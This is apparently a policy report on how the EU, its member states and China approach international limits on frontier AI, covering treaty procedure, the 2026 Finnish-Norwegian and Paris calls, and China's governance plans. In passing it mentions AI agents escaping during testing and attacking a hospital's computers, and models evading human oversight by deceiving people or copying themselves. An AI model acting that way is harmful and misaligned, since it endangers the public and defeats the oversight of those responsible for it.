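Some members of Parliament asked for international talks on very capable AI before von der Leyen did. In April 2023, twelve of them who were working on the AI Act called on her and Joe Biden to convene a summit where governments would agree on principles for developing, controlling and deploying "very powerful" AI. They were responding to an open letter in which the Future of Life Institute demanded a six-month pause in training the largest models. The members shared some of the letter's concerns but thought parts of it alarmist, and they did not ask for a pause.

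Parliament as a whole has voted on AI many times. The votes below are the most relevant to red lines and to frontier models.

| Date | What Parliament voted on | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2018 | Resolution calling for an international ban on lethal autonomous weapons | 566 | 47 | 73 |
| January 2021 | Resolution on AI and international law, including human control of weapons | 364 | 274 | 52 |
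| May 2022 | Resolution on AI in a digital age, calling on the EU to set global standards | 495 | 34 | 102 |
| June 2023 | Negotiating position on the AI Act, adding duties for foundation models | 499 | 28 | 93 |
| March 2024 | The final AI Act | 523 | 46 | 49 |

The three resolutions are appeals without legal force. The AI Act is binding, but its red lines are outright bans on particular uses of AI, such as social scoring, and do not limit how capable a model may be. None of the five texts calls for a cap on training compute or a ban on superintelligence. The majorities of 2023 and 2024 suggest that Parliament would readily support a treaty extending the AI Act's duties to other countries, but they are weak evidence of how it would vote on a halt.

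Negotiators must take Parliament seriously because of its veto. In 2012 it rejected ACTA, an international agreement against counterfeiting and online piracy, by 478 votes to 39, after the EU and most of its member states had already signed. The agreement never entered into force. Many members objected to its effect on civil liberties, and Parliament could well raise the same objection to an AI treaty that let inspectors monitor who uses large amounts of computing power.

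### The leaders in Dublin

The EU's national leaders held their first summit on AI on 13 November 2026. Costa said the aims were to make the EU more competitive and sovereign in AI and to contribute to international cooperation on governing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU leaders to meet in Dublin for AI summit next week* (2026). He invited Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, to speak on competitiveness and sovereignty, and Hinton to speak on security and AI's effects on societies. Hinton's subjects also included international governance, according to ABC Color's *La UE debatirá en Dublín cómo impulsar su economía con la IA* (2026).

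According to Infocom (2026), a Greek technology site, the preparatory note for the leaders was mostly about Europe's dependence on foreign suppliers. It listed computing power, advanced models, semiconductors, cloud services and AI software, and included the question of how public purchasing could help European firms. On risks, it covered disinformation in elections, foreign interference, privacy, discrimination, jobs and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Infocom's account includes neither loss of control nor a slowdown of frontier development, although both were themes of von der Leyen's speech two months earlier.

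The leaders did discuss international cooperation on the safety of advanced systems. Costa said afterwards that the EU's experience with the AI Act allowed it to help shape international standards in the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. The forum matters for an agreement that needs China, which belongs to the G20 and the UN but not to the G7. The EU is a member of the G20 but has no vote in the UN General Assembly, where its 27 states vote separately.

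The leaders met to exchange views rather than make decisions. The Irish presidency's *Informal meeting of EU Heads of State or Government* described the format as one for open political discussion, and Romania's president, Nicușor Dan, said the leaders had come to establish positions of principle, according to Calea Europeană's *Nicușor Dan, după primul summit în care liderii UE au discutat*. He said it was very complicated to regulate for safety without falling behind in an intense economic competition. Estonia and Finland had argued for a common EU system to respond to serious AI incidents, Boursorama (2026) reported. The EU could connect such a system to an international alert channel, but the leaders did not set up the system.

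They agreed to return to AI on 5 February 2027 at Alden Biesen, a castle in Belgium, as The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning* reported. They left open until then whether the EU should seek a treaty and what it should contain. They also put off discussing AI's effects on work, which will be a main subject of a social summit later in 2027.

At the European Council that followed on 26 November, leaders failed to agree on the EU's budget for 2028 to 2034, discussed a loan to Ukraine and considered candidates for the European Central Bank, according to Prompt Media's *Liderii UE nu au ajuns la un acord privind bugetul multianual 2028-2034* (2026). Neither that report nor Ekonomist's *Brüksel'deki zirvede bütçe düğümü çözülemedi* mentions any discussion of AI safety. The most closely related proposal was a 3% levy on the turnover of certain digital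 companies. EU leaders were closer to taxing large technology firms than to slowing them down, since von der Leyen said that a digital services tax had broad support.

In a later speech in Brussels, Costa again called for regulation and international cooperation. But The Brussels Times' *EU faces crossroads on enlargement, AI, and economy, Costa warns* reported that he also said the European Council should concentrate on strategic priorities and the hardest political differences rather than try to decide everything. The leaders could therefore give a treaty their political support and leave its content to the Commission and national ministers.

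### How the EU makes a treaty

Article 218 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lays down the procedure:

1. The Commission recommends negotiations. If the treaty mainly concerns foreign and security policy, the EU's foreign policy chief does so instead.
2. The Council of the EU authorises the talks, appoints the negotiator and can give instructions on what to seek.
3. Once there is a text, the Council authorises someone to sign it. It can also decide to apply the treaty provisionally, before ratification.
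4. Parliament gives or refuses its consent. It has this power whenever a treaty covers a field in which it makes EU law jointly with the Council, as it did with the AI Act.
5. The Council concludes the treaty, which is the EU's form of ratification.

Before the last step, any member state or EU institution involved can ask the Court of Justice whether the treaty is compatible with EU law. If the Court finds that it isn't, the treaty cannot enter into force unless the parties change it or the EU amends its founding treaties.

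The Council normally decides by qualified majority, which means at least 15 of the 27 governments, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. It needs unanimity when a treaty covers a field where EU legislation also requires it, such as foreign and security policy. So a single government could block an agreement on military AI, but not one on testing commercial models.

### What the EU can sign alone

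The EU may conclude a treaty alone when it has exclusive competence, which means that member states may no longer act by themselves in that field. It gains such competence partly by legislating. If an international agreement could affect common EU rules or change their scope, only the EU may conclude it. The Court of Justice established this principle in 1971, in a case about lorry drivers' working hours, and it is now in Article 3(2) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

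The AI Act gave the EU common rules for general-purpose models, which give it a strong claim to negotiate about those models. A treaty, for example, might require companies to notify an international body of any training run above 10^26 FLOP and to wait for an evaluation before selling the model. The AI Act already requires notice and evaluation from companies that sell in Europe, so the treaty would affect EU rules, and the EU could probably sign it without its member states.

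If the treaty also covered a model that the French defence ministry trained for its own use, France itself would have to accept that obligation, because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state and the AI Act exempts purely military systems. Models that a company uses only for research are harder to classify because the Act also has a research exemption. Some governments would argue that a treaty cannot affect EU rules where none exist. The Commission could answer that a treaty on unreleased models would change the scope of the Act.

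Applied to the six kinds of limit, this gives roughly the following division.

| Limit | Who would probably have to sign |
|---|---|
| Reports of incidents with commercial models | The EU |
| Common testing of commercial models | The EU |
| Rules for military use | The member states, perhaps with the EU |
| Capability thresholds for models on the market | The EU |
| A compute cap or pause that also covers government models | The EU and all member states |
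| A ban on superintelligence that also covers governments | The EU and all member states |

A mixed agreement is a treaty that both the EU and its member states have to sign. Each state then ratifies it under its own constitution, usually by a vote in parliament, and in Belgium this can involve regional parliaments too. In practice every member state has to agree, even if the Council could approve the EU's part by majority.

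CETA, the EU's trade agreement with Canada, shows how slow national approval can be. In October 2016 the Belgian region of Wallonia held up its signing for several days. Most of the agreement has applied provisionally since September 2017, but the French Senate voted against ratification in 2024. In September 2026 von der Leyen proposed turning CETA into a wider alliance that includes AI and cyber security. If the new parts involved national security, they could face similar delays.

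Negotiators can avoid some of the delay by splitting a treaty. In 2017 the Court of Justice found that the EU could not conclude its whole agreement with Singapore alone, because some of the investment provisions needed the member states' approval. The EU and Singapore divided the agreement, and the trade part entered into force in November 2019 without ratification by each member state. An AI agreement could have one part on commercial models, which the EU would conclude quickly, and another on government and military models. However, a rival power would care most about the second part, and might refuse to be bound by the first until the member states had accepted the second.

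Europe also has a precedent for joint verification. In 1973 Euratom, the nuclear community that shares its institutions with the EU, signed an agreement with its members without nuclear weapons and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Euratom's inspectors check that civilian nuclear material does not go into weapons, and the agency verifies their findings. A similar arrangement for data centres would need a new legal basis, because Euratom's inspection powers come from its own founding treaty.

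### A worked example: the Council of Europe's convention

The EU has already signed one AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature on 5 September 2024. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states and is not part of the EU. The convention requires its parties to ensure that AI systems, from design to retirement, are consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Governments must apply its rules to their own use of AI. For private companies, each party can either apply the rules directly or address the risks by other means.

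Parties must assess and reduce risks, give people ways to complain and tell them when they are dealing with a machine. They must also consider whether to impose a moratorium or ban on some uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights. This is the closest the convention comes to setting a limit, but a party can meet the obligation by considering a ban and deciding against it. The parties report to a joint conference, which has no inspectors and cannot impose fines.

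The convention's exemptions exclude much of what a treaty on frontier AI would have to cover. The convention does not cover national defence. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law. Research is exempt until a system becomes available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention might therefore apply to an agent that escaped during a test and attacked a hospital's computers, but not to the training of a far more capable model.

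The EU signed the convention on the first day, together with the United States under Joe Biden, Britain and others, but no EU member state did. The EU could sign without them because the AI Act covers much of the same subject matter and the convention leaves out defence. Ministers authorised the Commission to negotiate in November 2022. The Commission did not propose that the EU conclude the convention until mid-2025, more than two and a half years later, even though the treaty asks for little beyond existing EU law. Concluding it also requires Parliament's consent and a further decision by ministers.

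The convention enters into force after five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members. China did not take part in the negotiations. It could join only later, by invitation and with the agreement of all existing parties.

### Partners first, China later

The EU plans to begin with governments it trusts. Von der Leyen promised to cooperate on safety with Canada, Britain and "other like-minded countries", according to Euronews' *EU's von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026). Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, attended the speech at her invitation. On 20 November the EU and Britain agreed to launch a digital partnership that covers AI, according to *Britain, EU agree to launch a digital partnership* (2026) from WAM, the news agency of the United Arab Emirates. The EU already had such partnerships with Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada.

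This order makes practical sense because evaluators have to exchange details of dangerous capabilities, and Britain's AI security institute has long experience of testing frontier models. But none of these partners can replace China in a treaty on frontier development. Von der Leyen did not name China when she warned of adversaries "who see the world very differently from us", but it is the only country outside the West with several developers near the frontier. If Beijing suspects she meant China, it will not be quick to let European experts examine Chinese models.

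Since 2019 the Commission has officially regarded China as a partner, an economic competitor and a systemic rival. The partnership has produced little on AI. The two sides opened a High-level Digital Dialogue in September 2020 and met again in Beijing three years later, when Věra Jourová, then a Commission vice-president, and Vice-Premier Zhang Guoqing compared their approaches to AI, with Jourová's side stressing human rights. The most concrete result concerned the safety of consumer products sold online. In August 2024 the EU and China set up separate talks on cross-border data flows, which European companies wanted because Chinese rules made it hard for them to send business data home. At their summit in July 2025, the two sides issued a joint statement only on climate change.

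The EU has a less direct channel to Beijing on frontier AI than Trump, whose officials have at least agreed on an alert channel and an exchange of testing methods. It also has less to offer, since it builds few of the models that China would want restrained. But its AI Office can send questions to Chinese companies, as it did in August 2026, and its digital dialogue with China has met at the level of a vice-premier. The early-warning work that von der Leyen promised to Canada and Britain would be a modest first subject for that dialogue, and the EU could negotiate the civilian part without waiting for 27 parliaments to approve it.

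## Where do the EU's member states differ?

On 21 September 2026 Ursula von der Leyen signed "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", but the leaders of only eight of the EU's 27 member states signed it that day. Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched the call in New York during the UN General Assembly.

### The Finnish-Norwegian call

The signatories make three requests, according to the text in the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026):

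1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, with mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluators who have enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also ensure that countries in every region have access to scientific expertise and trusted evaluation.
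3. UN member states should build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an institution that can set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses capability thresholds.

The first two requests correspond to the two mildest kinds of limit. They would require little new from EU governments, because the AI Act and its Code of Practice already provide for testing and incident reports. The first request is addressed to companies, but a company can make tests mandatory only for itself, so a law would still be needed to bind the others.

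The third request goes further because it includes capability thresholds and verification. But if a model crossed a threshold, the states would only have to meet, not stop anyone, and for now they would only explore the idea. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out that the leaders did not define the thresholds or set up an agency.

They asked for neither a pause nor a slowdown. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* noted this, as did the Romanian site DCNews, relaying a Politico report. Støre came closest to asking for one. He said the most advanced models must develop at a pace that lets people keep control of them, according to the President of the Republic of Finland's *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). That could mean slowing development, but he did not say what pace would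 be slow enough or who should enforce it.

Stubb told Politico that he was worried about biological weapons designed with AI, cyberattacks by autonomous agents, and robots that kill without a human command, though he was not predicting an apocalypse. His "personal preference" was a UN body like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites, but he wanted to keep other options open so that nobody would reject the body merely because it belonged to the UN. Støre also made the comparison to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). He hoped that the G7 and Britain's coming G20 presidency would take up the subject, because he found those groups more focused than the UN.

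Donald Trump responded the next day by telling the General Assembly that the United States rejected any attempt to build a "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (Karadeglija, 2026). Stubb still thought that guardrails would be in the interest of both Washington and Beijing.

Some critics of the call wanted more. Matthias Spielkamp, who heads the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, said that society was losing control over the companies that make the technology rather than over the technology itself. He argued that an international agreement would take years, while the EU and the US government could already enforce existing laws and threaten executives with prison or their companies with fines in the billions (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). Enforcement would be faster, but the AI Act may not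 cover models that a company keeps for its own use.

### Who signed, and who stayed outside

The eight EU states were Finland, Denmark, Estonia, Latvia, the Netherlands, Ireland, Germany and Spain. At launch, 22 leaders signed, representing 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland had two signatories, Stubb and his prime minister, Petteri Orpo. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries, so one more government may have joined.

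France was not on the Finnish presidency's list of 21 September, and later reports disagree on whether it joined within days. The other EU states missing from that list were Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Cyprus, Czechia, Greece, Hungary, Italy, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Malta, Poland, Portugal, Romania, Slovakia, Slovenia and Sweden.

These 19 governments did not necessarily oppose the statement. The organisers left it open for others to endorse, and some leaders may not have signed because nobody had asked them in time. Von der Leyen's signature did not commit these governments to anything, since the Council decides whether the EU negotiates a treaty.

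### The Paris Call for AI Safety

Seven weeks later, Emmanuel Macron gathered about 50 participants, some in Paris and others by video. On 9 November they agreed on the Paris Call, which, unlike the September statement, includes promises by named companies. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), the meeting continued talks that politicians and AI executives had begun at the G7 summit in Évian in June.

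The signatories committed themselves to the following:

- Governments, developers and researchers will set up a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models. It will cover cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and loss of control. They will publish the results that are not sensitive in a standard format, in one public repository.
- They will improve early warning and the reporting of serious incidents, and study whether to create a dedicated mechanism for international cooperation.
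- Developers will disclose what their models can do, where they fail and what risks they carry. They will let qualified outsiders evaluate the models and build in ways to shut them down.
- Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers, and will clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage that crosses borders.

The repository may be the most useful part, because if laboratories reported their tests in the same format, a government could compare two models without relying on each company's description of the danger. The shutdown mechanisms apply to systems already running and do not oblige anyone to stop training more capable ones.

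Six states signed the declaration at launch: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. NTV's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı. Güvenlik bildirimi imzalandı* (2026), citing the Canadian prime minister's office, also lists ten companies: Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Four non-profits also signed, including LawZero, which Yoshua Bengio founded. Google, Meta and the American and Chinese governments did not sign, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*.

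The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also took part, but their governments were not among the six. Macron therefore overstated the agreement when he wrote afterwards that he had secured commitments "from everyone", as quoted in NDTV's *Emmanuel Macron Warns Of AI Risks, Seeks Stronger Safety Measures* (2026). Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan as an endorser, but Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed after the meeting that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews (2026).

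The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan noted that the list of participants included no official EU representatives. This is surprising because the European Commission enforces the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models. The three EU states that signed promised a framework for testing and incident reports. In a treaty, they would probably have to leave both subjects to the EU.

The organisers left the Paris Call open to new signatories and set no timetable or penalties. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he did not object to its contents, but that similar voluntary promises had failed before because no regulator followed them up.

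### The dispute over foundation models in 2023

Three years before these calls, France, Germany and Italy tried to keep binding rules for such models out of the AI Act. Parliament wanted to impose duties on the developers of "foundation models", then the usual term for large models on which others build products. Spain, which was chairing the Council, worked on a compromise with stricter duties for the most capable models. At a technical meeting on 10 November 2023, the French, German and Italian representatives opposed this approach, and Parliament's negotiators walked out.

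Later that month the three governments proposed in a joint paper that developers instead publish "model cards", short descriptions of a model's abilities and limits, and follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties. They argued that the danger lies in how people apply AI rather than in the technology itself. A government that believes this can accept a ban on a particular use but hardly any limit on development, because a limit such as a compute cap applies before anybody has used the model.

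France and Germany each had a young AI company to protect. Mistral had started in Paris that spring, and Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, had just raised a large sum from German industry. Both companies lobbied against the rules. Cédric O, who had been France's digital minister until the year before, was an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder.

The three governments lost most of the argument, as the December 2023 agreement included binding duties and the compute threshold. Macron complained within days that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented, but all 27 governments, including France's, approved the text in February 2024. Less than a month later, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which embarrassed politicians who had defended Mistral as Europe's independent alternative to the American companies.

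The Code of Practice kept the idea of a code of conduct, but it is backed by binding law. Mistral signed the Code, although a week before its publication the company's head, Arthur Mensch, had joined other European executives in asking for a two-year delay to the AI Act.

### France

French policy has been fairly consistent since then. Macron accepts international coordination on AI safety as long as France helps lead it and French companies can keep growing.

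The Prime Minister of Canada (2026) listed coordination on AI safety among the priorities of France's G7 presidency in June. On 20 September, a day before the Finnish-Norwegian launch, Macron appeared beside Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who called on the United States, China, France and Canada to work together on regulation. The two agreed that leading AI nations "must collaborate" on governance, according to Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*. Macron also proposed an international organisation for AI during 2026, so he doesn't object to new institutions as such. He may have preferred a French initiative to one that others had written.

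France has also shown that it can get China to sign a text on AI. Europe 1's *Sommet de Paris : 61 pays, sans les États-Unis* reported that China was among 61 countries that called for "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI at France's summit in February 2025, while the United States and Britain did not sign. To get this agreement, France settled for a text that put no limits on anyone.

Macron also wants French AI to grow. France's public investment bank has held shares in Mistral since the company's first funding round. On 2 December 2026, three weeks after the Paris Call, Macron and five other national leaders signed a declaration on European technological and industrial leadership with the heads of eight companies, including Mistral. He said of the technology race that "we want to win it", according to Dagens PS's *Kristersson och Ericssons vd skrev under AI-upprop i Paris*. The next day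 he asked for more public money for AI.

These positions are compatible as long as the limits are mild. Shared tests would threaten Mistral less than a compute cap, which might keep it permanently behind the American companies. French ministers made a similar argument in 2023 about much weaker rules, so they would probably resist a cap unless it let Mistral catch up first.

### Germany

Germany has moved further than France. In 2023 its government, then under Olaf Scholz, opposed binding duties for foundation models. In September 2026 Friedrich Merz signed a call for mandatory testing and for an institution that would convene states when AI crosses a capability threshold. His digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, has said he wants an international body for AI like the one for nuclear energy.

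In the meantime, Merz had taken office in 2025 with a different coalition. Aleph Alpha had given up competing to build the largest models and was selling tools to companies and public authorities, so the German government had less to protect. The summer's attacks by AI agents had also given it a concrete danger to respond to. It is hard to say which change mattered most, since each would have moved the government in the same direction.

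Germany's position has also changed less than it seems. Merz signed a statement with no legal force, whereas in 2023 his predecessor's ministers were negotiating a law with fines. Germany is also still interested in frontier models. With France and the Commission, it planned a European Frontier AI Initiative, due to launch in early 2026. *Frontier AI Initiative*, a paper by the think tank CFG, described the project as the best-funded non-profit AI project in the world. CFG wanted it to concentrate on making models more reliable, which would suit a country that supports international testing. Merz also signed the industrial declaration of 2 December.

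He was not among the first signatories of the Paris Call, although the German company Black Forest Labs was. No German leader is listed among the heads of government who took part in the meeting, so the absence of his signature is weak evidence of his views.

### Finland, Estonia and the Netherlands

Finland has done more than any other EU state to raise frontier AI with other governments. President Stubb helped write the September call and signed the Paris Call. At the Dublin meeting in November, Finland backed a common EU system for responding to serious AI incidents. Stubb says countries can compete, cooperate or withdraw, and that they should cooperate.

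Finland has no frontier developer to protect, but it wants computing power that it can rely on in a crisis. In *Speech by FM Elina Valtonen at Chatham House, London*, the foreign minister compared this with the country's emergency stockpiles of essential goods. She argued that a country that cannot meet its essential needs risks having others limit its choices. She added that Finland's need for computing power had nothing to do with the race for frontier AI. If Finland keeps to that distinction, it could accept a cap on very large training runs and still build the data centres it wants for hospitals, companies and the army.

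Estonia's prime minister, Kristen Michal, signed the September call, and in Dublin Estonia joined Finland in asking for the response system. Estonia has relevant experience. In 2007 cyberattacks disabled the websites of its government, banks and newspapers, and NATO's cyber defence research centre has been in Tallinn since 2008.

The Netherlands and Finland are the only EU states among the first signatories of both calls. The Dutch government also published the September statement, and its prime minister, Rob Jetten, joined Macron's industrial declaration. Dutch interests are more complicated than Finnish ones because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips and bought about a tenth of Mistral in 2025. The Netherlands would therefore have a stake in almost any limit on computing power, and its control over exports of ASML's machines gives it more influence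 than its size suggests.

### Italy, Poland and Sweden

Italy joined France and Germany in the 2023 dispute and was absent from both calls at launch. At home, however, its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about a month in 2023 and acted against DeepSeek in January 2025. That autumn Italy became the first EU state with a comprehensive national AI law, which makes harmful deepfakes a crime. These measures protect people from AI products already in use, which fits the 2023 paper's argument that governments should regulate applications. The Italian company Domyn signed the Paris Call, although the Italian government did not.

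Poland was also missing from both first lists. It has no developer near the frontier, so a limit on frontier training would do little direct harm to its industry. Its absence is therefore harder to explain than Italy's, and it would be wrong to infer a policy from it.

Sweden belongs with these two. Its prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, called in June 2025 for a pause in applying the AI Act because companies lacked the technical standards they needed to comply. He was not on the September list but signed the declaration of 2 December, which the Swedish government published in *Deklaration om att stärka Europas ställning som en ledande kraft inom teknik* (Regeringskansliet, 2026). The French presidency says the declaration's five industrial projects could add as much as 150 billion euros a year to Europe's economy, but it has not shown how it calculated the figure.

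### Which limits have they endorsed?

The table shows what each state supported when the two calls were launched in September and November 2026. A blank means that the state did not sign a call with that content at launch, but it may not oppose it. The table leaves out bans on particular uses because the AI Act's bans bind all 27 states.

| State | Shared incident reports | Independent testing | Meeting of states at a capability threshold | Compute cap, pause or ban on superintelligence | Source |
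|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | Yes | Yes | Would explore it | | President of the Republic of Finland, NTV |
| Netherlands | Yes | Yes | Would explore it | | President of the Republic of Finland, NTV |
| Germany | Yes | Yes | Would explore it | | President of the Republic of Finland |
| Estonia | Yes | Yes | Would explore it | | President of the Republic of Finland |
| Denmark, Ireland, Latvia, Spain | Yes | Yes | Would explore it | | President of the Republic of Finland |
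| France | Yes | Yes | | | NTV |
| Italy, Poland, Sweden | | | | | |

The fifth column is empty because neither call contains a cap, a pause or a ban. The states differ over how far mild limits should go and who should organise them.

### What explains the differences?

The interests of national AI companies explain the 2023 dispute well. France and Germany both fought rules that might have hurt their companies. Those interests explain 2026 less well, when Mistral, Black Forest Labs and Domyn all signed the Paris Call. The German and Italian governments did not sign, but they can hardly have stayed out to protect Black Forest Labs and Domyn, which did. The companies had little reason to refuse, since the text contains no capability threshold and no penalty.

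Fear of Russia can at most partly explain which member states signed in September. It might explain why Finland, Estonia and Latvia did, especially since Stubb named cyberattacks as a main concern. But Poland and Lithuania also border Russia and did not sign, while Ireland and Spain, which are far from Russia, did.

Some of the governments that did not sign plausibly wanted to avoid annoying Washington, given how Trump received the idea. Yet two of the three Baltic states signed, although they depend on American military protection as much as anyone in Europe. The risk to them was small because the call asked nothing of the United States in particular. A treaty that restricted American companies would be a much harder test of their independence from Washington.

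Party politics is the weakest explanation for these differences. The September signatories include the Christian Democrat Merz, the Socialist Pedro Sánchez of Spain, the Danish Social Democrat Mette Frederiksen and the liberal Jetten. Kristersson, whose party sits with Merz's in the European Parliament, did not sign.

Existing diplomatic ties fit the September list better than any of these explanations. Eight Nordic and Baltic countries consult each other regularly on foreign policy. Norway, Iceland and four of the six that belong to the EU signed at launch, compared with only four of the EU's other 21 members. Stubb and Støre probably first approached the governments they knew best. Macron's first signatories likewise included Canada, with which he had been discussing AI for months.

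The two lists are a poor guide to how governments would vote on a treaty. A binding text would bring back the company interests of 2023, and voting strength in the Council would then matter more than personal connections. The eight September signatories have about 38% of the EU's population. Adding France would bring them to about 53%, and adding Italy as well would bring them to about 66%, just over the 65% needed for a qualified majority but still five governments short of the required 15. France, Italy and Poland together have about 36%, so they could block a decision if one other state joined them.

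## What has China proposed, signed and refused?

China did not sign the Finnish-Norwegian call of September 2026 or the Paris Call that November, but it has been publishing its own plans for governing AI worldwide since 2023. It asks for risk assessment, testing and shared warnings, but none of the plans contains a cap on training compute, a halt, or a right to inspect laboratories.

### China's own plans

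Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a Beijing forum for countries in the Belt and Road programme, China's scheme for building infrastructure abroad. In it, China asks governments to test AI systems according to risk and manage them in tiers, and asks developers to make their systems easier to explain and predict. China also wants people to always remain in control of AI.

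Much of the rest concerns who may build AI. China says every country, whatever its size, strength or social system, should have an equal right to develop and use it. China opposes exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt the supply chain. It does not name the United States, which had tightened its restrictions on AI chips the day before. China also supports discussion at the UN of an international institution to govern AI, but does not say what powers it should have.

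Premier Li Qiang presented a longer text, the Global AI Governance Action Plan, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published its own AI action plan. Most of the Chinese plan's 13 points are about development: computing infrastructure, data, open-source software, energy use, and AI in industry and public services. The point on safety calls on countries to assess risks promptly, build testing systems, share information about threats and cooperate in emergencies. These measures fall under the two mildest kinds of limit.

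On the same day, Li proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization with provisional headquarters in Shanghai. Xi promoted it at the APEC summit in South Korea that autumn. China wanted the organisation to promote cooperation on innovation, help countries that are falling behind, and coordinate rules. It left the membership and structure to be negotiated with interested governments. The proposal included no inspectors and no authority over developers, so the organisation as China first described it would resemble a development agency more than the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Stubb and Støre took as their model. China did not ask for stronger powers, though the members could grant them.

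In the autumn of 2026, Chinese officials' main demands were almost the same as in 2023. On 15 September Guo Jiakun, the Foreign Ministry spokesman, said that China wanted the UN to play the main role in governing AI, according to ETV Bharat. On 16 November his colleague Mao Ning opposed dividing AI development and governance along political or ideological lines, according to EconoTimes' *China Rejects Political Divisions in AI, Says U.S. Summit Talks Continue* (2026). The next day Guo called American export controls "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction", according to Global Times' *China reiterates stance on US export controls after Trump’s chip remarks*.

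China has also consistently promoted AI aid for poorer countries. It proposed a General Assembly resolution on the subject in 2024, then founded a group of states at the UN with Zambia to promote training and infrastructure. Open-weight models also help these countries, since a government with little money can run them without paying an American company. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes Beijing as trying to win over the rest of the world with open-source AI.

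The demand for equal rights is compatible in principle with some strict limits, such as a cap on training compute that applied equally to Chinese and American companies. But China could not easily accept a cap while the United States restricted its access to chips, because Beijing would see one country limiting another in the name of safety. China would therefore probably raise export controls at the first meeting about any compute cap.

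### What China has signed

China's record on civilian declarations is closer to the EU's than its absence from the two 2026 calls suggests. For the UN texts, the table gives the position of EU member states.

| Date | Text | China | EU | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Signed | Signed | Joint study of risks from frontier AI |
| March 2024 | General Assembly resolution drafted by the United States | Co-sponsored | Member states joined the consensus | Safe and trustworthy AI for development |
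| May 2024 | Seoul Ministerial Statement | Did not sign | Signed | Work towards shared thresholds for severe risks |
| July 2024 | General Assembly resolution drafted by China | Proposed it | Member states joined the consensus | Help for poorer countries in using AI |
| February 2025 | Paris summit statement | Signed | Signed | Open, inclusive and ethical AI |
| August 2025 | General Assembly resolution on a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue | Joined the consensus | Member states joined the consensus | Shared evidence and regular talks |
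| February 2026 | General Assembly vote to appoint the panel | In favour | No member state voted against | Approval of 40 experts |
| February 2026 | New Delhi summit declaration | Signed | Signed | Wider access to AI, voluntary cooperation |

The earliest of these texts, the 2023 Bletchley Declaration, contains the strongest warning about danger. China, the United States, the EU and others agreed that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm, whether deliberate or accidental. They were particularly concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the difficulty of keeping such systems in line with human intentions. They committed only to studying the risks together and developing policies at home.

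Seoul is the only gap in China's column, and it matters because the ministers there came closest to discussing a limit. They described models that could help someone make a biological weapon, or evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying themselves, and agreed to work on thresholds at which such risks would become severe. China may have been unwilling to join a process that others had already shaped, rather than opposed to thresholds. It had taken no part in the leaders' session the day before, when the United States and its allies adopted their own declaration.

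The Chinese company Zhipu did join Western developers in signing voluntary commitments in Seoul. The signatories agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they set themselves. The Chinese government had not made such a promise, but it evidently allowed Zhipu to make one. The companies also promised to publish safety frameworks, which the leading Chinese developers had still not done, according to the LessWrong post on emergency measures.

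The two UN bodies in the table suit China's approach well. Neither can examine a model or tell a state what to do. The scientific panel has 40 experts, two of them Chinese, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks and opportunities. Its mandate excludes military AI, and it may inform policy but not prescribe it. Governments, companies and researchers discuss the panel's findings at the Global Dialogue, and the resolution scheduled the first meetings for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

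In February 2026, only the United States and Paraguay voted against appointing the members of the UN's AI panel. European governments have thus voted with China and against their main ally on UN governance of AI. These votes committed China and the European governments to little, because the panel places no obligations on AI developers.

None of the civilian texts that China declined to sign contained a cap on compute or a halt to AI development, so its refusals do not show how it would respond if other governments proposed either.

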